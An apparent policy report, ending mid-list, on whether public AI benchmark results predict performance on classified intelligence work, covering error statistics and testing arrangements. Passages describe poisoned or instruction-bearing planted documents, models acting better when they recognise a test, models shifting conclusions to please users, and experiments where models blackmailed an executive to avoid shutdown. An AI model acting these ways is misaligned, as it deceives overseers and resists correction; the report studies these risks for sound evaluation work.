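Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for military staff because identifying aircraft needed no special expertise. Their later study weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public had. Cadets are also an imperfect substitute, because they have not spent years with one intelligence system and a wrong answer in a survey has no consequences. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to bias.

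Professional analysts could be more or less likely than students to accept a model's false claims. An analyst who has followed one militia for ten years may spot an error that would fool any student. The same analyst may also trust the model because it has been right many times before, or accept its answer because a commander is waiting. Unclassified scenarios, such as those in DASH-3, leave out the data that professionals know best, which probably makes people perform worse relative to the machine than they would in their usual work.

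Comparisons between two versions of a tool are likely to carry over from students to cleared analysts better than absolute error rates. If showing the source halves the number of errors that students accept, it is worth trying with cleared analysts. But a commander could not use the students' 20% error rate to predict how many mistakes those analysts will miss.

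## How far public test results carry over to classified work

An operator who uses public test results to predict how a model will handle classified cases has to make several assumptions. A careful tester can satisfy some of them by running enough cases. Others depend on facts about the classified work that the developer doesn't have.

### From a score to a prediction

Suppose a developer has its model summarise 1,000 public documents, and graders find a serious error in 30 of the summaries. The *measured error* is 3%. If *n* is the number of cases and the loss *L* is 1 for a bad summary and 0 for a good one, then:

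measured error = (1 ÷ n) × Σ L

The developer really wants the *expected error*, which is the average loss over all documents of the same kind, including those that nobody has tested. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify using the first number to estimate the second:

1. The test cases are independent of the model, so the developer hasn't trained it on them.
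2. The cases are independent random draws from a single population.
3. There are enough of them.

These conditions only justify a prediction about more documents from the same public population. To predict performance on classified reports, the developer needs two more premises: that the model does about as well on related kinds of documents, and that the test measures what matters in the real job. If analysts mainly need to know how far to trust each source, the second premise is false for a test that counts wrong names in summaries.

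Image recognition provides some of the best evidence on the first premise. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the field's measure of progress. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set with new photographs collected in the same way. Models did 11% to 14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite several later studies with the same pattern and conclude that rankings carry over much better than scores.

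If language models behave similarly, an agency can use public benchmarks to decide which model to try first, but not to predict how many mistakes it will make. Even the ranking of models is uncertain, because few language benchmarks have a proven link to practical work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, assumes that researchers have properly validated few benchmarks, if any. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the relationship between academic scores and practical usefulness as largely unmapped.

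### When two good studies don't add up

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why an official can't always bridge the gap by combining studies, even if each one is sound. For example, if one study shows that a model makes few mistakes and another shows that reviewers catch most mistakes, the two together may not show that the finished work is safe. Reynolds compares five features of each study, and a difference in any one needs its own evidence.

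| | A public test | The classified work |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model alone | The model with the integrator's software, instructions and search tool |
| Cases | Mostly news reports | Mostly intercepted conversations |
| Conditions | One document at a time | 400 documents a night |
| Outcome | Errors in the draft | Errors left after review |
| Period | The version on sale in March | The version in use in October |

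Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to two leading products. Even if the databases were excellent, the vendors had no evidence about what the software did with them. An integrator who promises reliable summaries because every claim links to a genuine intelligence report makes the same kind of argument.

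Studies can also match on all five features and still be misleading. Suppose model A makes an error in 10% of its drafts, usually by inventing a source, and reviewers catch 95% of these errors. Model B makes an error in 4% of its drafts, usually by leaving out a warning, and reviewers catch 10% of these. After review, 0.5% of A's drafts still contain an error, compared with 3.6% of B's. Model B has the better benchmark score but produces about seven times as many drafts with uncaught errors, and an average catch rate for both models would hide this.

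An operator can avoid most of these problems by testing its own system on its own cases. The public score then matters only for choosing which models to test.

### Correcting for a different mix of cases

When a direct test isn't possible, statisticians can sometimes adjust a public result. Suppose the developer's 1,000 documents were 900 news reports, with 18 errors (2%), and 100 transcripts of conversations, with 12 errors (12%). The operator's work is 30% news and 70% transcripts. The adjustment gives each test case a factor *w*, which is larger for kinds of cases that are more common in the real work than in the test:

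expected error in the real work = average of (w × L) over the test cases

w = share of this kind in the real work ÷ share of this kind in the test

Here *w* is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or one-third, for news reports and 0.70 ÷ 0.10, or 7, for transcripts. The corrected error is:

(0.90 × ⅓ × 2%) + (0.10 × 7 × 12%) = 0.6% + 8.4% = 9%

The model is therefore wrong three times as often in the real work as in the public test, although its error rate on each kind of document is no higher.

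The formula has two conditions. First, every kind of case in the real work has to appear in the test. If some of the work consists of handwritten notes and the test has none, the formula requires dividing by zero. Second, the tester has to know the real mix of cases. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), which applies the formula to maps, likewise states that the formula gives the true error only if the factor *w* is known.

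Classification prevents a developer from listing all the kinds of documents in the work, because some come from secret collection methods and have formats that no outsider has seen. It also prevents the developer from learning the mix, since even a count of intercepts by language would reveal whom the United States is listening to. The developer might learn some of the kinds from the benchmark datasets that the 2025 contracts allow the Department to share. But a sample that officials have chosen because it is safe to share probably won't have the same mix as the classified work.

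The operator is better placed than the developer to measure the mix, because it has the documents and can count each kind. A developer can help by publishing a separate error rate for each kind of document, so that staff on the classified network can calculate the overall rate for their own mix. They can't do this from a single overall figure of 3%. If nobody has counted the documents, staff can still infer from the separate rates of 2% and 12% that the overall rate lies between them, provided there are no other kinds of document.

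Even with both conditions met, the corrected error rate can be unreliable, because this type of adjustment can be unstable in small samples (*Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, 2026). In the example, one more error among the news reports would raise the corrected rate by 0.03 percentage points, but one more among the transcripts would raise it by 0.7. Twelve errors in 100 transcripts are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 20%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

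The adjustment can also make a system less useful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When 30% of requests fell outside a system's scope, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) dropped to 75%. Exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

### Rare failures

Suppose testers give a model 300 target files and it gets every one right. A model with a true error rate *p* will do this with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. By the usual 95% standard, the testers can rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. At a 1% error rate, a staff that relied on the model for 1,000 nominations would get about 10 wrong.

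After *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Lowering that limit to one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row. If two people each spend 20 minutes grading every answer, the grading takes 2,000 hours, or about a working year for one analyst, which is hard to fit within the Department's 30-day target for new models.

A single error can change the result of a test of ordinary size. Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that will accept memos from an AI system if the rate of serious defects is below 3%. If one memo in 200 has a serious defect, the upper limit on that rate is 2.35% and the system passes. With two, the limit rises to 3.11%, and the firm can't yet tell whether the system meets its standard.

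O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, points out in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* that these limits hold only if the trials are independent and interchangeable. O'Brien warns that earlier questions in a conversation can affect later answers. Asking several questions about the same file causes a similar problem. If the 300 questions come from only 30 files, and a model that misreads a file gets all ten questions about it wrong, the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10% rather than 1%.

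### Untested work

Now suppose the tests cover 80% of a unit's work, with an error rate of 2%, and nobody has tested the other 20%. If *u* is the error rate in the untested part, then:

total error = (0.80 × 2%) + (0.20 × u)

If tests cover 80% of a unit's work and the model makes errors in 2% of that part, its total error rate could be anywhere from 1.6%, if it makes no mistakes in the untested part, to 21.6%, if it gets everything there wrong. In 1,000 nominations, that means between 16 and 216 errors. More tests of the same 80% would not narrow this range. Without any assumption about the untested work, the unit would have to test about 97% of its work to guarantee a total error rate below 5%.

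Neither extreme is likely. If the unit had good reason to think that the error rate on the untested work was at most 20%, the upper end would fall to 5.6%. That reason has to come from someone who knows what the untested work involves. The developer usually doesn't know this, and can't know whether its tests cover 80% of the work or 30%.

### Rare targets

Base rates matter as much in searching for targets as in forecasting attacks. Suppose a model flags 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 2% of other sites. The table compares a public test in which half the sites are targets with a search of 100,000 sites, of which 1,000 are targets.

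| | Public test | Real search |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 500 | 1,000 |
| Other sites | 500 | 99,000 |
| Real targets flagged (95%) | 475 | 950 |
| Other sites flagged (2%) | 10 | 1,980 |
| **Share of flagged sites that are real targets** | **98%** | **32%** |

The model is equally good at telling targets from non-targets in both columns, but only about a third of the sites it flags in the real search are targets. The other 1,980 may be farms, schools or workshops, and someone has to rule them out before a strike. For 90% of the flagged sites to be real targets, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing that a model achieves that rate would require testing it on about 3,000 non-targets in a row without a false alarm.

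The developer can measure both of the model's error rates on public images, but the number of real targets in the area has to come from intelligence. The operator may have only an estimate of that number, and should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic one.

### Choosing what to test

Language models are hard to test thoroughly because people use them for so many things. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes the set of possible tests for a general-purpose model as extremely large, and notes that testers have no standard way to measure whether they have tested enough.

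O'Brien recommends starting with the *factors* that could change the result, such as the user's experience, the wording of the prompt, the task, the format of the documents and the quality of the collection. Each factor has several *levels*. For example, a document might be a clean digital file or a poor scan. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, so testers have to prioritize the factors that matter most in the operation. A short trial can help identify them. If twenty clean reports and twenty garbled ones produce very different error rates, text quality belongs in the main test.

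Testers can then cover every *pair* of levels with far fewer cases. Four factors with three levels each give 81 combinations, but the nine in this table include every pair.

| Source | Language | Text | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | English | Complete | Agree |
| Intercept | Arabic | Garbled | Contradict it |
| Intercept | Russian | Cut off | Out of date |
| Agent's report | English | Garbled | Out of date |
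| Agent's report | Arabic | Cut off | Agree |
| Agent's report | Russian | Complete | Contradict it |
| News article | English | Cut off | Contradict it |
| News article | Arabic | Complete | Out of date |
| News article | Russian | Garbled | Agree |

Testing with this table would expose a model that fails on garbled Arabic, because one row contains that pair. It could miss a model that fails only on truncated Arabic intercepts, since no row combines all three properties. Testers who know the work should add the dangerous combinations by hand. Nothing in the table is secret, so a developer could run a version of the tests with invented documents.

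Spreading a test over many kinds of cases weakens the evidence on each. If 300 trials are split over nine kinds, each gets about 33, and a model that makes no errors on one kind could still have an error rate of nearly 9% there. A cautious operator who doesn't know the real mix of cases would plan for the highest of the nine upper limits, because the overall error rate can't exceed the rate for the worst kind. This may make a good model look bad, but the remedy is to run more trials on the worst kinds rather than report a more flattering average.

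Testers use *stress tests* to look for the conditions under which a model fails. O'Brien suggests prompts that contain a false statement, questions whose correct answer is "no", and questions that the documents can't answer. Testers can also reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it.

Evaluations should separately test how a model responds to pressure from the user. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) evaluated 14 leading models on data analysis. The models that were most accurate on neutral requests were often the ones that changed their conclusions most when the request favored a particular answer. An agency that chooses a model by benchmark score alone may therefore get one that is unusually likely to report what a commander hopes to find.

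Stress test results should include each case as well as the average, because an analyst whose report the model handles worse gets no benefit from improvements on other reports. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Improvements and declines cancelled out, so the typical overall score changed by less than one percentage point, even though scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.

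### Planted and manipulative sources

The examples so far have assumed that a given kind of document is equally hard in the test and in the real work. Deception, which can ruin a model's calibration, also makes this assumption false, because an intercepted fake order may look exactly like hundreds of genuine ones.

Reweighting can't correct for a change in which answers are correct. In *Available Guardrails*, when the correct answers changed but the mix of cases stayed the same, the mix gave no sign of the change. New correct answers from people helped a little. After a small change, they restored precision to 91%, but the system had to decline about half of the requests it had previously answered. After a larger change, the system stopped answering altogether. Monitoring was also slow and mostly missed a small change even after 2,000 checks.

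Some planted material targets the model itself. A web page might include hidden text with instructions for any model to ignore other reports about a certain building. A false document can also mislead a model without containing instructions. Many systems answer a question by fetching the few documents that seem most relevant, so an adversary who can guess the question can write a page that matches it closely. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack of this general type, which uses camouflaged documents to poison a model's sources.

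Average error rates are a poor guide here because an adversary doesn't choose documents at random. Suppose a false document has a 1% chance of fooling a model. A tester who tries 300 may well report an error rate of 1%, but an adversary who tries the same number has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works and can then reuse it. Classification prevents the adversary from watching the real system respond, but the operator's model is often closely related to a commercial one that anyone with an account can test documents on.

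American intelligence agencies are funding research on the problem. IARPA's *BENGAL*, a two-year programme that began in 2026, has teams from Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. One of its three topics is poisoned sources, where the teams are to find ways to judge a source's quality, infer its intentions and extract reliable information from biased or incomplete material. Los Alamos National Laboratory is a testing partner for the prototypes. IARPA's *BENGAL Presentation* (2023) set the goal of letting agencies "work resiliently with imperfect models", which is more realistic than waiting for a model that cannot be fooled.

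The programme also supports *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text. A good detector could help against an adversary who floods the internet with generated articles. But it would not catch human-written lies, and it might flag an honest report drafted with AI.

Models have also struggled with unreliable sources that nobody planted. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a common fault of AI research tools was treating jokes or rumours as reliable information. Today's tools are probably better at this, but professional deception is usually harder to recognise than a joke.

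A tester can measure the effect of planted material by running the same file twice, once with a false document and once without. O'Brien lists several types of document to include, among them obsolete, contradictory and deliberately poisoned ones. The tester should record whether the system fetched the document, whether the answer changed, and whether the model warned the user. Such a test can reveal vulnerabilities, but passing it doesn't show that the system is safe against tricks the tester didn't think of.

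### Models that recognise a test

More cases also won't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model agrees to write a false threat summary in 10% of real requests, but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure:

(0.80 × 2%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 3.6%

With 3,000 trials instead of 300, they would get a more precise estimate of 3.6%, and the real figure would still be 10%.

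Current evidence shows that models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Its main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of three commercial families the newest model did best.

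Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never do so unprompted. The real conversations in their study were also mostly ordinary chats and programming sessions, so the scores don't show how well a model would recognise a test built from intelligence reports. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be distinguished from real ones by the internal activity of all six models it examined, even though the models weren't asked to look for a difference.

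Whether models act on this recognition is much less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model can register the difference without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Chupilkin also found a large effect, but in an experiment where the models were told outright that they were in a test.

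The risk that a model behaves differently in tests than in real use probably varies with what the test measures. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. There is little obvious reason why a model would locate a photograph less accurately in real use, so Anthropic's targeting scores are probably affected less than measures of willingness, such as how often a model marks a school as a target or starts a war in a simulation.

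Testers can check by writing two versions of the same request, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real work. The difference between the two results is what *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* calls the *safety validity gap*:

gap = |result in the test-like version − result in the realistic version|

If a model's refusal rate falls from 60% to 45% when the request looks real, the 60% figure is unreliable. A small drop is reassuring only if the model treats the realistic version as a real request.

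Developers can also count how often a model mentions being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) found that the Beam model did this at similar rates in safety tests and in real traffic, except in one test of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A developer can't make this comparison for classified work because it never sees the real traffic, but the operator could if the software keeps the model's reasoning.

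### Do contrived tests exaggerate the danger?

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) applies these concerns to national security. It defines misalignment as a system's pursuit of a different goal from the one its developers intended, and argues that ordinary tests may not reveal it. In one example, a program learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program seemed to have learned to collect the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right-hand end, a fault that more tests with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed.

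However, much of the alarming evidence about language models comes from invented scenarios. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models that controlled a fictional company's email often blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics objected that the story was unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that so many cues would rarely occur together in real life. CNAS accepts that models have behaved worse in experiments than in actual use.

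It replies that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and limits how much assurance a developer can give about ordinary scenarios. It also cites tests on conversations representative of real use, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations that its own reasoning contradicted. GPT-5 is now old, and newer models may do this less, but invented citations are a fault that intelligence analysts have to worry about.

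The blackmail experiments prove that models could behave this way, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it would happen on a classified network. The critics are therefore right to reject the experiments' percentages as forecasts. A contrived scenario can also understate the danger, because a model may recognise it and behave better. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80% of some misalignment tests, up from under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse. Contrived tests can thus overstate or understate the risk, and nobody knows which error is larger, so their percentages are neither upper nor lower bounds on the real rate.

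Models may also behave differently in military work, because a real request about missiles and code names may resemble fiction or a test more than an ordinary office request does. A model might become more careful, or it might treat the consequences as imaginary. CNAS notes that only limited research has examined whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely. It recommends building test environments that closely imitate national security systems, as armed forces already do for cyber operations.

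It also recommends exercises that assume the model is misaligned. A team of people gets the same access as the model, such as permission to read files and send messages, and tries to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. Since people play the model's part, its ability to recognise a test can't distort the result. The exercise shows whether anyone would notice the model misbehaving, but not how likely it is to misbehave.

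## Ways to test behind the classification barrier

Tests on real intelligence work would settle many of the doubts about public tests, but that work is on classified networks and the people who know the model best are outside them. Agencies and developers can bring the two together by moving different things across the barrier: a person, a test, an imitation of the data, the model itself, or a description of what went wrong.

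| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who sees the test cases | What can go back to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared company staff | Operator's network | Operator and a few company employees | General advice, once an official approves it |
| Developer's test kit | Operator's network | Developer and operator | A score |
| Stand-in data | Developer's computers | Developer and the experts who helped write it | Everything |
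| Sealed government test | Government's computers or the developer's | The testing body | A score or verdict, if the government agrees |
| Secure enclave | A locked system that both sides trust | Only the owner of the data | Scores agreed in advance |
| Error categories | Operator's network | Operator | Types of fault and rough counts |

### Cleared company staff

The simplest arrangement is for the model's developer to send in one of its own employees. OpenAI, whose contract lets its engineers work inside military commands, says it will also have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". An engineer with a need to know can compare the prompt, the retrieved documents and the answer to find out whether the model misread a report or the search tool retrieved the wrong one.

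The engineer will have trouble reporting what she saw when she returns to headquarters. Suppose she saw the model mistake a missile's nickname for a person's name. She can't repeat the nickname or show anyone the document, and the fact that the unit reads such documents may itself be secret. If an official approves, she can tell her colleagues that the model handles nicknames badly, but they will have no example to reproduce.

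Headquarters also hears only about the faults that its few engineers happen to notice, so it can't calculate an error rate. Because those engineers work for the supplier, an operator deciding whether to renew the contract should have someone else count the mistakes.

Another option is to keep the corrections inside the classified network. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager, describes training a general model further on classified documents in an air-gapped network. Cleared analysts then correct and rank its answers, and the model learns from the rankings. The developer gets no feedback, and the resulting model differs from the one the developer tested. The unit also has to repeat the training whenever it adopts a new version. Stackpole gives no test figures. He relies on the software having to find and cite a document for every answer, but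 a model can cite a real document for a claim that the document doesn't contain.

### A test kit from the developer

A developer can also supply a test with the model, made up of invented or public cases, the correct answers and a scoring program. The operator runs the test on the classified network and compares the score with the one the developer got outside it.

Giving the developer's and operator's copies of the model the same questions is a good way to find faults in the installation. If the developer's copy answers 91% of 1,000 questions correctly and the operator's copy answers 78%, someone may have compressed the model too far, or the software may be cutting off long documents. But matching scores show only that the two copies work alike, not how well either would handle classified reports. The developer also wrote the answers, so the questions can easily end up in the training data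 for its next model.

A Brazilian study shows that such a test needs little equipment and that the settings matter a lot. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline system for air force image analysts. It searches a military manual on identifying radars, antennas and command posts, and answers questions with references to the text. They ran three models on one computer with a laptop graphics card.

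The test used that manual and ten multiple-choice questions in Portuguese about its fundamentals, mainly electromagnetic waves and antennas. The models did not have to identify a target in an image or read an intelligence report. Four air force analysts took the same test with the manual open.

| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
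| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5, letter of the answer only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, with reasons | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasons | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, with reasons | 5 | 7.4 |

Dantas and his co-authors write that the system matched the human score in 7.1 minutes. But that score, eight out of ten, was the lowest of the four human scores, and Qwen was that fast only when it gave no reasons, which an analyst needs in order to check an answer. With reasons, Qwen still got eight right but took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst, who also scored eight. With only ten questions, a score of eight is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

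Llama scored two points lower when it had to explain its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that explaining leads small models into mistakes, but they also changed a setting that controls how random the answers are, and a difference of two questions could easily be chance. A test kit therefore has to keep the answer format and settings constant, or the operator's score won't be comparable with the developer's.

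The Brazilian system also changes as people use it. When an analyst marks an answer as bad and adds a comment, the software turns the comment into a standing instruction, up to a limit of 15. After one reviewer asked for numbered lists, the system kept using them. A system that passed a test in March may have a dozen new instructions by April, so the operator should run the kit again.

The study did not test analysts working with the system's help, which the team plans to do next. For comparison, the four analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7.

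### Stand-in data: the nuclear classifier

People who work with classified material can write much better imitations of it than outside researchers, who have to guess what it looks like. The best-documented case involves a tool for spotting dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic wanted software that would notice when someone was asking Claude for help with building a weapon. The people who know which questions are dangerous work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. Much of their knowledge is classified, so they couldn't hand it over. Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so it couldn't hand over their conversations either. Anthropic describes how the two sides worked around this:

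1. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year *red-teaming* Claude in a secure environment, which means that they deliberately tried to make it give dangerous help.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
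3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email.
4. The company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate a synthetic test set, with some harmful prompts and some harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
5. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

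In this test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmful prompts, *h*, but it follows from those figures:

0.962 = 0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h), so h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

A set of 300 prompts would therefore contain about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the actual false alarm rate could be nearly 4%, or up to 4,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

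Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. At the time, events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. Another Anthropic tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to classify them as harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

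Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well in practice, but gives no detection or false alarm rate for real traffic. A detection rate would be hard to measure, because someone would have to search the unflagged conversations for harmful ones. The company acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic ones rarely capture.

The method let the NNSA share what it knew with Anthropic through a list, some examples and a set of corrections, and no secret document had to leave the agency. But the last step would have failed on a classified network, because Anthropic found the mistake about the news by reading the flagged conversations. If an intelligence agency installed a similar filter, only its own staff could find such a mistake.

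Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership also looked for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Stand-in data for that purpose would also be incomplete, because experts have to leave out whatever is too sensitive to imitate. The test would therefore have the least coverage of the most unusual classified work.

### Military doctors as testers

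People who know the real work can also look for faults directly. CDAO tried this with medical chatbots in a pilot and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that they found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The testers came from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and the military's medical university, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The technology non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

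The 800 findings work out to about four for each of the 200 clinicians who tested the models. They don't give an error rate, because the number of attempts isn't included and several testers may have reported the same fault. The testers were also looking for problems rather than using the models normally. The reusable test data that CDAO planned to build from the findings would be useful for longer than the count, because testers can turn each example of a model misreading a clinical note into a question for every later model.

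An intelligence agency could copy this method, but not easily on the same scale. Few people have both the clearance and the need to know for any one subject, and attacking a model would take time away from their normal work. The data they produced would also be classified, unless they wrote about invented countries.

### Sealed government tests

A government body can test every new model on the same secret set of questions. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of this work. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

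By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a joint task force. The agreements also support voluntary product improvements, so at least some findings can go back to the developers.

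Developers often supply the centre with models that have reduced safeguards or none. If the models on military networks rarely refuse requests, these versions may resemble them more closely than the public versions do. But the centre tests for abilities and risks that matter to national security, such as skill at attacking computer networks, and those results don't show how often a model drops a caveat from a summary.

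Scale AI, which CDAO engaged in 2024 to develop ways of testing language models, has published results from DualChem, a sealed test it built with CAISSI. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The roughly 30 models Scale tested typically got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous, and how often they answered didn't depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones.

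Keeping a test sealed is hard when the model is commercial, because questions sent over the internet pass through the developer's servers. Unless the developer supplies a copy of the model, the tester must trust the developer not to keep the questions. Mistakes in a sealed test's answer key also last longer because nobody outside can point them out. If 5% of the 600 answers in the key were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%.

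The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, uses tests to accredit models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency's director announced a pilot in August 2024 to set a government standard for the robustness and reliability of computer vision models. The agency has since invited companies to submit models to a 90-day accreditation process, and passing could help them win contracts, according to isstracker.pl's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Both the pilot and the accreditation process cover only vision models. A 90-day process for language models would take three times as long as the Defense Department's 30-day target allows.

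### Why a score can be secret

A score can reveal sensitive information even if it contains no names or documents. Suppose a model translates 83% of intercepted calls correctly in one dialect and only 55% in another. An enemy who learned this could use the harder dialect for important calls. Even without the numbers, the names of the dialects would reveal whom the agency was listening to.

Error counts can reveal how busy a unit is. If a unit has reported 12 faults in every 1,000 summaries and then reports 60 in one week, it must have summarised about 5,000 documents that week. A sudden rise to 15,000 might show that an operation was near. American rules let officials classify a collection of facts that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. An official therefore has to consider what a new score would reveal when combined with all earlier scores before releasing it.

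President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of AI models. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners.

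The order lets developers learn the results "as appropriate", then gives the NSA's director the power to make "such a determination". US Senator Budd (2026) takes this to mean the decision to share results, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean the decision on whether a model is above the threshold.

The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reported that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. In September the administration reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for key documents, but it later refused to hand them over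 (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Developers can't train a model to score just below a threshold they don't know, but secrecy also means that nobody outside can check the test. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers, so using them is a practical way to get a second opinion without publishing anything.

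After press reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Budd asked the White House to allow publication where possible, arguing that open results help other researchers. Some results have come out since, including the overall DualChem scores in October. Publishing an overall score while keeping the questions secret is a reasonable compromise for a chemistry test, but it would be riskier for a test built from an agency's own intercepts.

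### Secure enclaves

In every arrangement so far, someone has to show the other side something or trust it with a copy. A *secure enclave* is a locked computing environment that lets a model and a set of data meet without either owner seeing what belongs to the other. In the strictest version, the processor keeps everything in its memory encrypted. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the operator agree on a scoring program, and both inspect it.
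2. The enclave proves to both of them that it is running that program and no other.
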